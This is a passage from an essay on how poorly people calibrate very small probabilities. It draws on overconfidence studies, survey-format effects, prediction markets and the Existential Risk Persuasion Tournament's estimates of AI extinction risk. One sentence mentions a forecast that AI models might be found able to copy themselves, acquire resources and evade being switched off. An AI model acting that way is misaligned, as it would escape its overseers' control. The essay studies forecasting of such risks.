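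Professional knowledge doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for interval estimates about both the IT industry and the university. Each group was about equally overconfident on its own subject and on the other group's. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed the true value about as often as the non-experts' intervals did.

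Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, give a convincing explanation of why people are overconfident. They distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in a process, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the process. One of their questions asked about the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. The variation in commutes from person to person is aleatory. Someone who has never been to Philadelphia also faces epistemic uncertainty, because they may put the whole distribution ten minutes too low. To allow for such errors, their stated distribution needs to be wider than the real one.

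In three experiments, people's distributions were roughly as concentrated as the real ones, so they had allowed for the variety in the world but hardly at all for their own ignorance. They knew they were ignorant but didn't know how to account for it. If this is right, telling people to be humble won't help much. Alpert and Raiffa had already tried that by urging their business students to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (a fractile is a quantile), and the students still missed 23% of the time.

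### Asking in a different way

How often people are wrong depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Soll and Klayman (2004) found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave intervals, and large differences between ways of asking for the interval. A researcher can ask for a single range that is 80% likely to contain the truth, or ask separately for a number that is 90% likely to be too low and another that is 90% likely to be too high. Both methods should produce an 80% range, but an essay written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern cites a comparison in which the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%. According to *Confidence interval construction and judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman thought that having to make two estimates leads people to draw on more evidence.

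Something similar happens when people judge an interval instead of producing one. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), from the psychologist Peter Juslin's group, overconfidence almost disappeared when people estimated how likely a given interval was to contain the true value. In a 1975 experiment described in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people who had to supply quantiles had a surprise rate of 34%, compared with 5% for people who had to state probabilities, such as the probability that Canada's population exceeded 25 million.

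Mandelkern's essay uses results like these to argue that the case that people are overconfident is overstated. That seems partly right. If the same beliefs give a hit rate of 39% or 57% depending on the wording, some of the error must come from the wording. This is also mildly good news for Ruth and Omar, because estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe means judging a given event, not producing an interval. Still, the surprise rate of 5% was more than twice the 2% it should have been, and it came from a small group answering 20 questions each. The experimenter also has to choose which values to ask about, which gives participants some information about where the truth might lie.

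### What a stated one in a thousand turns into

Nearly all of these studies concern intervals of 80% to 98%. Extending their results to higher confidence levels requires assuming how the errors are distributed, and the bell curve is the simplest choice.

People's 90% intervals commonly contain the true value only about half the time. On a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 50% interval extends 0.674. If someone's 90% interval is really a 50% interval, the true standard deviation is therefore 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4, times the stated one. A stated one-in-a-thousand tail begins 3.09 stated standard deviations from the middle, which is only 1.27 true ones, so the true chance of an outcome in that tail is about one in ten.

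Omar's estimate of one in a million corresponds to 4.75 stated standard deviations, or 1.95 true ones, so the corrected probability is about one in 39. Ruth's and Omar's estimates originally differed by a factor of a thousand, but after the correction they differ by a factor of four.

Better ways of asking experts for estimates reduce the correction needed for overconfidence. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time.

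| Intervals | Share that held the truth | True spread ÷ stated spread | Stated 1 in 1,000 becomes | Stated 1 in a million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, typical finding | 50% | 2.4 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 39 |
| 80%, two separate bounds | 57% | 1.6 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 580 |
| 80%, experts, four steps | 68% | 1.3 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 9,000 |

Even the experts in the last row, whose intervals were only about a quarter too narrow, would understate a one-in-a-thousand tail by a factor of eight, because a fairly small error in the spread causes a large error in the tail.

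The first row fits the other evidence quite well. It implies that 98% intervals should miss 34% of the time, close to the 32% average that Plous gives. Soll and Klayman also found that some intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be, which is a factor of 2.5. Further out, though, the bell curve seems to underestimate how often people are wrong. It predicts a surprise rate of about 21% for 99.8% intervals, but the rate for Alpert and Raiffa's students was 40%. Those students did worse than average in general, but even a correction based on their classmates' 46% surprise rate predicts only 33%. The students seem to have given much the same outer values whether the experimenters asked for one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

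Errors can also build up when an analysis combines many estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention a critique of the Rasmussen report, a large 1974 American study of nuclear reactor safety. The report set 5% and 95% limits on failure rates at every level of its analysis. If each range is too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling out.

These results don't provide a way to correct other people's probabilities. Applying the first row to a thousand lottery tickets, exactly one of which will win, would give each ticket a one-in-ten chance, and those chances would add up to a hundred winners. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that corrected numbers need not obey the laws of probability. They also warn that experts who suspect that someone will adjust their figures may start adjusting them in advance. So the table doesn't show that the risk from AI is one in ten, but it does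 suggest that a stated probability of one in a thousand rules out very little when it rests only on a person's sense of how far off they could be.

### People who get fast feedback

Some people are well calibrated, and weather forecasters are the standard example. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period just ahead, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only 3 percentage points on average. The forecasters in the last row of the table of surprise rates did about as well with temperatures. Plous reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. All these groups get regular feedback on their judgments. A bridge player finds out within minutes whether the contract was made, and a forecaster finds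 out the next day whether it rained.

Experiments confirm that feedback can improve calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, with nearly all of the gain coming right after the first round of feedback. The kind of feedback also seems to matter. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on people's own performance with what they call environmental feedback, and found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence.

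But the skill doesn't transfer very well to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others. Weather forecasters aren't calibrated on every kind of forecast, either. In a 1971 study by a Swedish researcher, 28 participants forecast average temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside what amounted to 98% intervals.

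The good results also come from probabilities much larger than one in a thousand. In two of the rain and weather studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, forecasters answered in steps of 10 or 20 percentage points, so the smallest nonzero probability they could give was 10% or 20%. The temperature forecasters' outer quantiles were 12.5% and 87.5%, which test tails of one in eight. The closest anyone came to one in a thousand was probably in 1906, when the government astronomer of Western Australia reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by confidence. Those he had marked "almost certain to be verified" came true 98.5% of the time, an error rate of one in 67, but he had not given a numerical probability beforehand.

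Forecasters have shown good calibration down to about one in ten, and perhaps, on a generous reading, to one or two in a hundred. The Weather Bureau's average error of 3 percentage points is small for a forecast of 40%, but for a forecast of one in a thousand it would mean being wrong by a factor of about thirty. Bridge players, similarly, rarely need to know whether a contract has one chance in a thousand or one in thirty.

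Feedback seems unlikely to improve anyone's calibration much further. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 questions, she could have up to an even chance of looking perfectly calibrated and being told she has nothing to correct. The problem is far worse for rare events, because a forecaster who gives one event a day a one-in-a-thousand chance should expect to wait nearly three years for one to happen.

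## Can people tell one in a thousand from one in a million?

Alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. When the institute asked the same sample again in a different way, the medians were one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction from AI.

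The second answer about AI was 600,000 times smaller than the first, a much larger gap than the factor of a thousand between Ruth's and Omar's estimates. In a country of 70 million people, a 2% chance of everyone dying amounts to 1.4 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 30 million amounts to about two. A government would immediately buy the £7 billion precaution if it relied on the first survey, but would reject it as far too expensive if it relied on the second.

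### What changed between the two surveys

People gave percentages in the first survey. In the second, they saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the change in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He suspected that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, and that some examples might help.

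The format and the examples changed together, and either could have lowered the answers. Someone who wants to express one in 30 million as a percentage has to write 0.0000033%, whereas in the "1 in X" format they only have to add zeros to X. But a list of examples that goes down to one in 10 million also suggests that answers of that size are normal. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader thought the format alone would have a large effect, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. Another expected the examples to have a larger effect.

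A clean test would randomly assign people to four groups and ask each person only once, since someone asked twice might take the second question as a hint that their first answer was too high. The two surveys cover only two of the four combinations.

| Median for extinction by AI | Percentages | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples of rare events | 2% | Not tested |
| Examples of rare events | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

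One commenter proposed something close to the two missing groups. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. The other would answer in odds after seeing only events at least as likely as dying in a car accident, which has a lifetime chance of one in 100. If the format accounted for most of the effect, the second group would give much lower answers than the first, and if the examples did, the reverse would be true.

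The institute has run a partial version of this test. It removed the rarest examples and asked again, and Karger reports that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may be badly calibrated, or they may mean only that the risk is very low. Either way, their number depends on where the list ends. Many people probably also meant "very unlikely" in their original answers and chose a number based on whatever they were shown.

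The ratio between the estimates barely changed, though. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought, but the respondents may have had a fairly stable view of how large the risk from AI is relative to other risks, and almost no view of how large any of them is in absolute terms.

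When the interview appeared in 2024, nobody had repeated the exercise with superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, speaking in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought the question through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but a smaller effect could still be very large. If the new format cut the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of a thousand, their estimate would fall to about one in 260,000.

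Asking for percentages doesn't produce stable answers either. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) mentions an earlier American survey in which the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In another American survey, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the median for extinction from any cause within 100 years was 5%. The surveys had different respondents, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be about right, because the risk from all causes includes the risk from AI.

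Karger's example of the problem is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission at the time. As he recalls it, a journalist asked Khan for the probability that AI causes human extinction, and she said she was an optimist and then answered "maybe like 15%".

### Forty-one ways to die

Researchers can check people's estimates of how many die from familiar causes, unlike estimates of extinction risk. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the classic experiments, which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and others published in 1978. College students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. In one experiment, participants learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and then estimated the yearly toll for the other 40.

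People usually knew which causes of death were the most and least common. But they overestimated rare ones, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, so their estimates covered a narrower range than the real figures. If estimates rise only tenfold for every hundredfold rise in true frequency, for example, people will judge a risk that is a thousand times as common as another to be only about 32 times as common.

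People also made large errors about particular causes of death. They thought that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They thought that homicide killed about as many as stroke, when stroke killed 11 times as many. Slovic and colleagues attribute such errors to availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Diseases killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicides, but two newspapers the researchers examined ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. Among equally common causes, people gave much higher estimates for those that appeared more often in the papers. This doesn't prove that the papers caused the errors, since editors may print what people already find important. Warning people to avoid these biases didn't help.

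Availability could push estimates of a disaster with no precedent in either direction. Extinction from AI is a vivid idea and the subject of many films, which could well inflate estimates of it. But nobody remembers an example of it, which could lower them. Slovic and colleagues quote a study of people living on flood plains who found it hard to imagine a flood worse than any they had seen.

### Small numbers that feel the same

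People who can't make a good estimate themselves might still respond sensibly to someone else's. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested this in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*. They told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and checked whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. The experiments included comparisons with other risks, such as dying in a car accident. People needed fairly rich context to judge the difference between two low probabilities, and the comparisons had to show them where a risk lay on the probability scale.

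Kunreuther and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability, which is that some numbers mean little to people who see them alone. Most shoppers don't know whether 2,000 lumens is bright for a projector, though all of them can see that 4,000 is brighter. Similarly, anyone who sees Ruth's and Omar's figures side by side knows that hers is a thousand times larger, but a minister who hears only one of them may react much the same way to either.

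*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* makes a similar point about what people will pay to remove risks. People may value removing two risks of the same dreadful outcome almost equally, even if one is 20 times as likely, because they focus on the outcome. The same may apply to extinction, which is about as dreadful as an outcome can be.

People can still know some tiny probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. But lottery operators can calculate those probabilities, and people relying only on a feeling are bad at telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

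### Overrating a risk and being too sure

These findings seem to contradict the experiments on extreme confidence. People who gave odds of a thousand to one that they were right were wrong far more often than one time in a thousand, so they greatly underestimated their chance of being wrong. Yet people greatly overestimate the number of deaths from botulism.

People can overestimate one small probability and underestimate another in the same answer. Slovic and colleagues report that 30% of participants in one experiment gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide kills more Americans than suicide, which was false. They overestimated deaths from murder because they could easily recall murders, and they trusted the result. They also underestimated the small probability that they were mistaken, because it had no name or news coverage to bring it to mind.

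The random errors that make near-certain claims turn out false too often can also make people overrate rare hazards. Suppose an insurance clerk labels 200 hazards, of which 100 have a real chance of one in ten and 100 have a real chance of one in a thousand. The clerk gives ten hazards from each group the other group's label and labels the rest correctly.

- The hazards that really have a chance of one in a thousand get an average label of 1.09%, because the clerk called ten of them one in ten. The clerk has overrated the rare hazards elevenfold.
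- The hazards that the clerk *calls* one in a thousand have an average real chance of 1.09%, because ten of them are really one in ten. The clerk's small probabilities are too small by a factor of eleven.

The experiments on causes of death measured what people say about events already known to be rare, whereas the confidence experiments started with people's statements and tested whether they were true. A government that hears "one in a thousand" from Ruth also has to start with the statement, because it doesn't know the truth.

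That doesn't necessarily mean she should raise her figure. The clerk's label was too low because half of the hazards were fairly common. If nearly all of them had a real chance of one in a million, most of those labelled one in a thousand would be less likely than that, and the label would be too high on average. So the right correction depends on what kind of hazard AI is, which is what Ruth and Omar disagree about.

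### How the question sets the direction of error

People tend to ignore a very unlikely event until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call this a Heisenberg effect in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), because measuring people's concern changes it. If they are right, a survey about extinction will tend to overstate how worried people usually are.

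People's probability judgments can also differ from their behavior. According to *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, people overestimate rare events when they judge probabilities but give them too little weight when they make repeated choices. In a field study of reactions to suicide bombings, people believed immediately after an attack that the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

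People's estimates also depend on how many possible causes they are shown. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and divided a hundred failures among them. Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. Their "other" category should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Someone who has read a list of ways AI could kill everyone will therefore probably give a higher number than someone who hasn't, even if both would find every item on the list equally plausible.

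But adding detail can also lower the estimate. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) discusses experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path to it. Each path has a low probability, which some people seem to mistake for the probability of the outcome. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect.

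Wording can affect people's judgments even when the probability stays the same. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to the possibility that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. A 0.1% chance of a coincidental match sounds damning, but the same probability means that about a thousand people would match in a city of a million.

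The direction of these errors affects policy. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, mentions that some advocates of precaution argue governments should treat one in 100 million as if it were one in 100,000 if forecasters can't tell the two apart. A reader replied that people are much more likely to say one in 100,000 when they mean one in 100 million than the reverse, because one in 100,000 already seems to cover the least likely things they can think of. That fits the first survey of college graduates. It fits the second less well, since people there may have written one in 30 million without meaning anything so precise.

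### Better ways of asking

Comparison with known risks is the most promising remedy, and Karger demonstrated it on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is about one in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised the estimate to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000, so the comparison reduced the error from more than a factor of 20 to less than a factor of two.

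This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the approach would work on average. The comparison helped because Rodriguez knew something about both lightning and stings. Knowing how often newborns become president doesn't help anyone estimate the risk from AI, but it does help them see what their answer implies. Half of the people in the second survey gave answers implying that AI is at most a third as likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 as a random newborn is to become president. Some of them might have changed their answer if they had seen this comparison.

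The reader who replied to Morris also suggests choosing the order of magnitude first. The forecaster says whether the chance lies between one in 10 and one in 100, between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and so on, and then narrows it down. On an ordinary scale, such as a 20-centimetre line running from 0% to 100%, one in a thousand and one in a million both lie within a fifth of a millimetre of the 0% end. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports a similar problem with cancer specialists, who confirmed that its scale of words and numbers hardly allowed for probabilities very close to 0 or 1. A scale with one step for each factor of ten puts Ruth and Omar three steps apart. But it still has to end somewhere, and people who choose the lowest number on any list will choose the lowest step, so researchers would need to vary the length of the scale and see whether the answers change.

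Karger and colleagues would avoid tiny numbers where possible by splitting an event into a chain of conditional steps. If a catastrophe needs five things to happen, and each has a one-in-four chance given the ones before it, the total is about one in a thousand. Omar's one in a million would need an average of about one in 16 per step. People can practise on probabilities of this size, but the errors multiply. Someone who estimates each step a third too low gets a total almost eight times too low. A chain also leaves out any route to catastrophe that nobody thought of.

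Consistency checks can catch some of the remaining errors. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a war in the next three years is less likely than a war in one of those years. Checks can also compare an answer with facts outside the survey, such as that a typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. If the risk of extinction by 2100 were one in 15 million and the yearly risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. If the risk by 2100 were 5%, it could expect to last about 1,500 years. The lower risk looks far too optimistic unless humans are exceptionally hard to wipe out. The higher one would have been absurd for most of human history, but people who give it are usually worried about technologies that didn't exist then. Passing such checks doesn't make an answer right, since Ruth and Omar would both pass most of them.

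In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute set out to test whether any of this works. Morris describes plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. By September 2024, a large experiment led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but that he didn't know whether the result would hold up. The institute does not appear to have published the results.

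Even a clear success would mostly concern risks such as lightning and bee stings, for which the answer is known. Karger hopes to move in stages to harder questions, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time. Past frequencies help less with that question because technology may change the risk. The stages would show how quickly accuracy falls as the records become less useful. Accuracy at the last stage, extinction by AI, would still have to be extrapolated from the earlier ones.

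## Do the best forecasters stay accurate on rare events?

If anyone can estimate the probability of rare events accurately, superforecasters should be able to. Much of their reputation comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team competed in a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The questions included whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013 and how many people would die in naval clashes in the East China Sea.

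The project won by a wide margin. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that the project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could read classified information.

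The project's best method was also on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That is impressive for questions about foreign politics, but it doesn't show whether the method's small probabilities were accurate. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 49% and one in a million both count as being on the right side.

### Questions between 10% and 90%

The organisers wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, so they asked about events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance in advance. Asking whether a nuclear war will kill more than 100 million people tomorrow wouldn't help, because nearly everyone gets it right. Rare events are also underrepresented in the wider field. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions with a true probability between 20% and 80%.

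Forecasters in the tournament could still give very low numbers, because the probability of an event can fall as its deadline approaches. The chance that a president loses power by 31 December might be 30% in June and below 1% on 30 December. *Forecasting tournaments* describes the winner as whoever moved probabilities fastest towards zero for things that didn't happen and towards one for things that did, without making too many serious mistakes. This takes skill, but much of it is noticing that time is running out, which doesn't help anyone estimate a risk that extends to 2100. A hundred daily forecasts on one question also share one outcome, so they provide far fewer than a hundred tests.

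Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge sound statistical reasons to expect that the power of their methods to improve forecasts "will fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". When they wrote, nobody had tested whether the project's selection and training could produce teams that cope with such events, and nobody knew at what probability the methods would stop helping. They had an incentive to claim more, because they were replying to Nassim Taleb and others who had attacked the project for neglecting extreme risks.

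One of their illustrations shows why the benefit might shrink. In it, both groups of forecasters raise an alarm before half of the events that happen. Superforecasters also raise a false alarm for 16% of the events that don't happen, and ordinary forecasters for 31%. If half of all events happen, 76% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct, against 62% for the ordinary forecasters. But if only one event in a thousand happens, about one in 320 of the superforecasters' alarms is correct, against one in 620. The superforecasters' alarms are still about twice as likely to be correct, but a government would find nearly all of them to be false. The illustration also assumes that the superforecasters' skill carries over in full from ordinary questions to rare ones, which nobody had tested.

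In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) provide the best evidence that exact numbers are worth giving. They rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from the project to the coarse steps implied by phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the finer distinctions had carried information. But a test like this can barely detect the value of precision at very low probabilities. Rounding a correct forecast of 23% to 20% adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier penalty, while rounding a correct forecast of one in a thousand to zero adds 900 times less.

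### Long shots on websites and markets

Forecasting sites and prediction markets have settled far more questions than IARPA asked, so they seem a better place to check small probabilities. Market prices are hard to beat on average. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of human and AI forecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price with those questions. The test had covered 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did better after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested.

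Prices are much less reliable for long shots. Racetrack bettors pay too much for them, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of 6.4 million horse starts in the United States. Bettors got back about 39 cents of every dollar they put on horses at 100 to 1 or longer, compared with 77 cents on horses picked at random. Even after allowing for the track's cut, the long shots won only about half as often as their odds implied.

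A further problem with prediction markets is that traders earn too little from correcting a price that is slightly too high. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some disaster happens within a year, and it trades at one cent although the real chance is one in a thousand. A trader who knows this can bet against the disaster by putting up 99 cents, for an expected profit of 0.9 cents after a year. That is a return of about 0.9%, and a savings account may well pay more. At an interest rate of 4%, even a contract on something impossible could stay at nearly four cents, unless the market pays interest on the money at stake. So a market price of 1% or 2% may only mean that nobody finds the contract worth selling.

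Calibration charts can also make small probabilities look better tested than they are, because they group forecasts and compare each group's average with how often the events happened. Suppose a website has 1,000 settled questions with forecasts below 1%, half at 0.9% and half at one in 10,000. If every forecast is right, about 4.55 of the events should happen. If the events forecast at one in 10,000 are really ten times as likely, the expected number rises to 5. That difference is too small to detect, so a chart could show perfect calibration below 1% even if half the forecasts in that group were too low by a factor of ten.

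### The tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, asked superforecasters directly about extremely unlikely events. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. The correct count must be the one in Williams's similar summary on biological risks, which lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

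The superforecasters qualified either in a 2015 study of the Good Judgment Project's top performers or in later short-range tournaments. The institute found many of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than a random sample of specialists. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, and then discussed them in teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The institute next merged these into mixed teams, and at the last stage each team saw what the others had concluded. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and also had to explain them, which produced more than five million words. These were the final medians for AI:

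| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

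The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, the same as Omar's estimate for 2100. The experts put it 200 times higher. For extinction by 2100, the two groups differ by a factor of eight, which is still a large gap for people who had spent months reading each other's arguments.

Superforecasters and experts did agree that the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, is about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Karger attributes this to past asteroid impacts, which provide a base rate. The agreement also counts against the idea that experts simply give higher numbers to everything. It suggests that skilled people can arrive at similar tiny probabilities when they have a long record to work from, and that AI is harder to forecast because it has no such record.

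Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when nobody is likely to prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. That may explain why the disagreement persisted, but it doesn't show who was right, because the sceptics' long-run forecasts were just as hard to prove wrong.

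The institute couldn't score forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so it instead used reciprocal scoring, which gave the highest scores to participants who best predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median forecast for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, or about one in 1,100, almost exactly Ruth's figure. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their own group, the median was 0.24%.

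Hadshar mentions evidence that this method identifies the most accurate forecasters on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it works for questions about 2100. The superforecasters' higher scores also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Those scores may therefore reflect familiarity with their peers' views rather than skill at estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone.

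### Later estimates

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the medians predate the recent boom in AI. The institute followed up with the study of 22 people in which the sceptics' estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought that they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but they hardly changed their views.

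The study also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the two groups' estimates closer. Even the best question would close only about one percentage point of the gap on average. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find leading AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. They said they would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1% if that happened.

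In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various disasters would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Their combined figure for AI was 10%, which is much higher than the tournament's figures for 2030, but for a far smaller disaster. The six individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One forecaster reported moving back and forth between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range, compared with a fortyfold range across the group.

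Samotsvety's estimates for rarer disasters show how much skilled forecasters can disagree when they have no useful record. For an alien invasion, the three answers ran from one in a thousand to one in 400 million, a factor of 400,000. Volcanoes have erupted throughout history. The record helped, but two reasonable methods still gave answers more than a factor of ten apart. Counting past eruptions gave a chance of 1.5% to 5% per decade, while working from how often eruptions of each size occur and how likely they are to hit a city gave 0.09% to 0.48%. Samotsvety settled on 0.2% to 2%. A forecaster's estimate for AI, which has no such record, is unlikely to be more precise.

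### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

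Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or a rule that assumed current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. The forecaster who always answers "zero" has the same advantage until a disaster happens. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

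The forecasters did worst on the questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
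| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise at 2.3% doesn't prove that anyone is badly calibrated. A person who gives that probability to 38 independent events should expect about one of them to happen. The more worrying fact is that all four results went the same way. However, rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones. Four independent results would favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65, if each group were treated as a single forecaster. For a single surprise, the experts have only a modest advantage, because they were also surprised and their probability was just two to four times as high.

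Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. For the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times. So a general habit of expecting too little change can't fully explain the superforecasters' mistake about AI.

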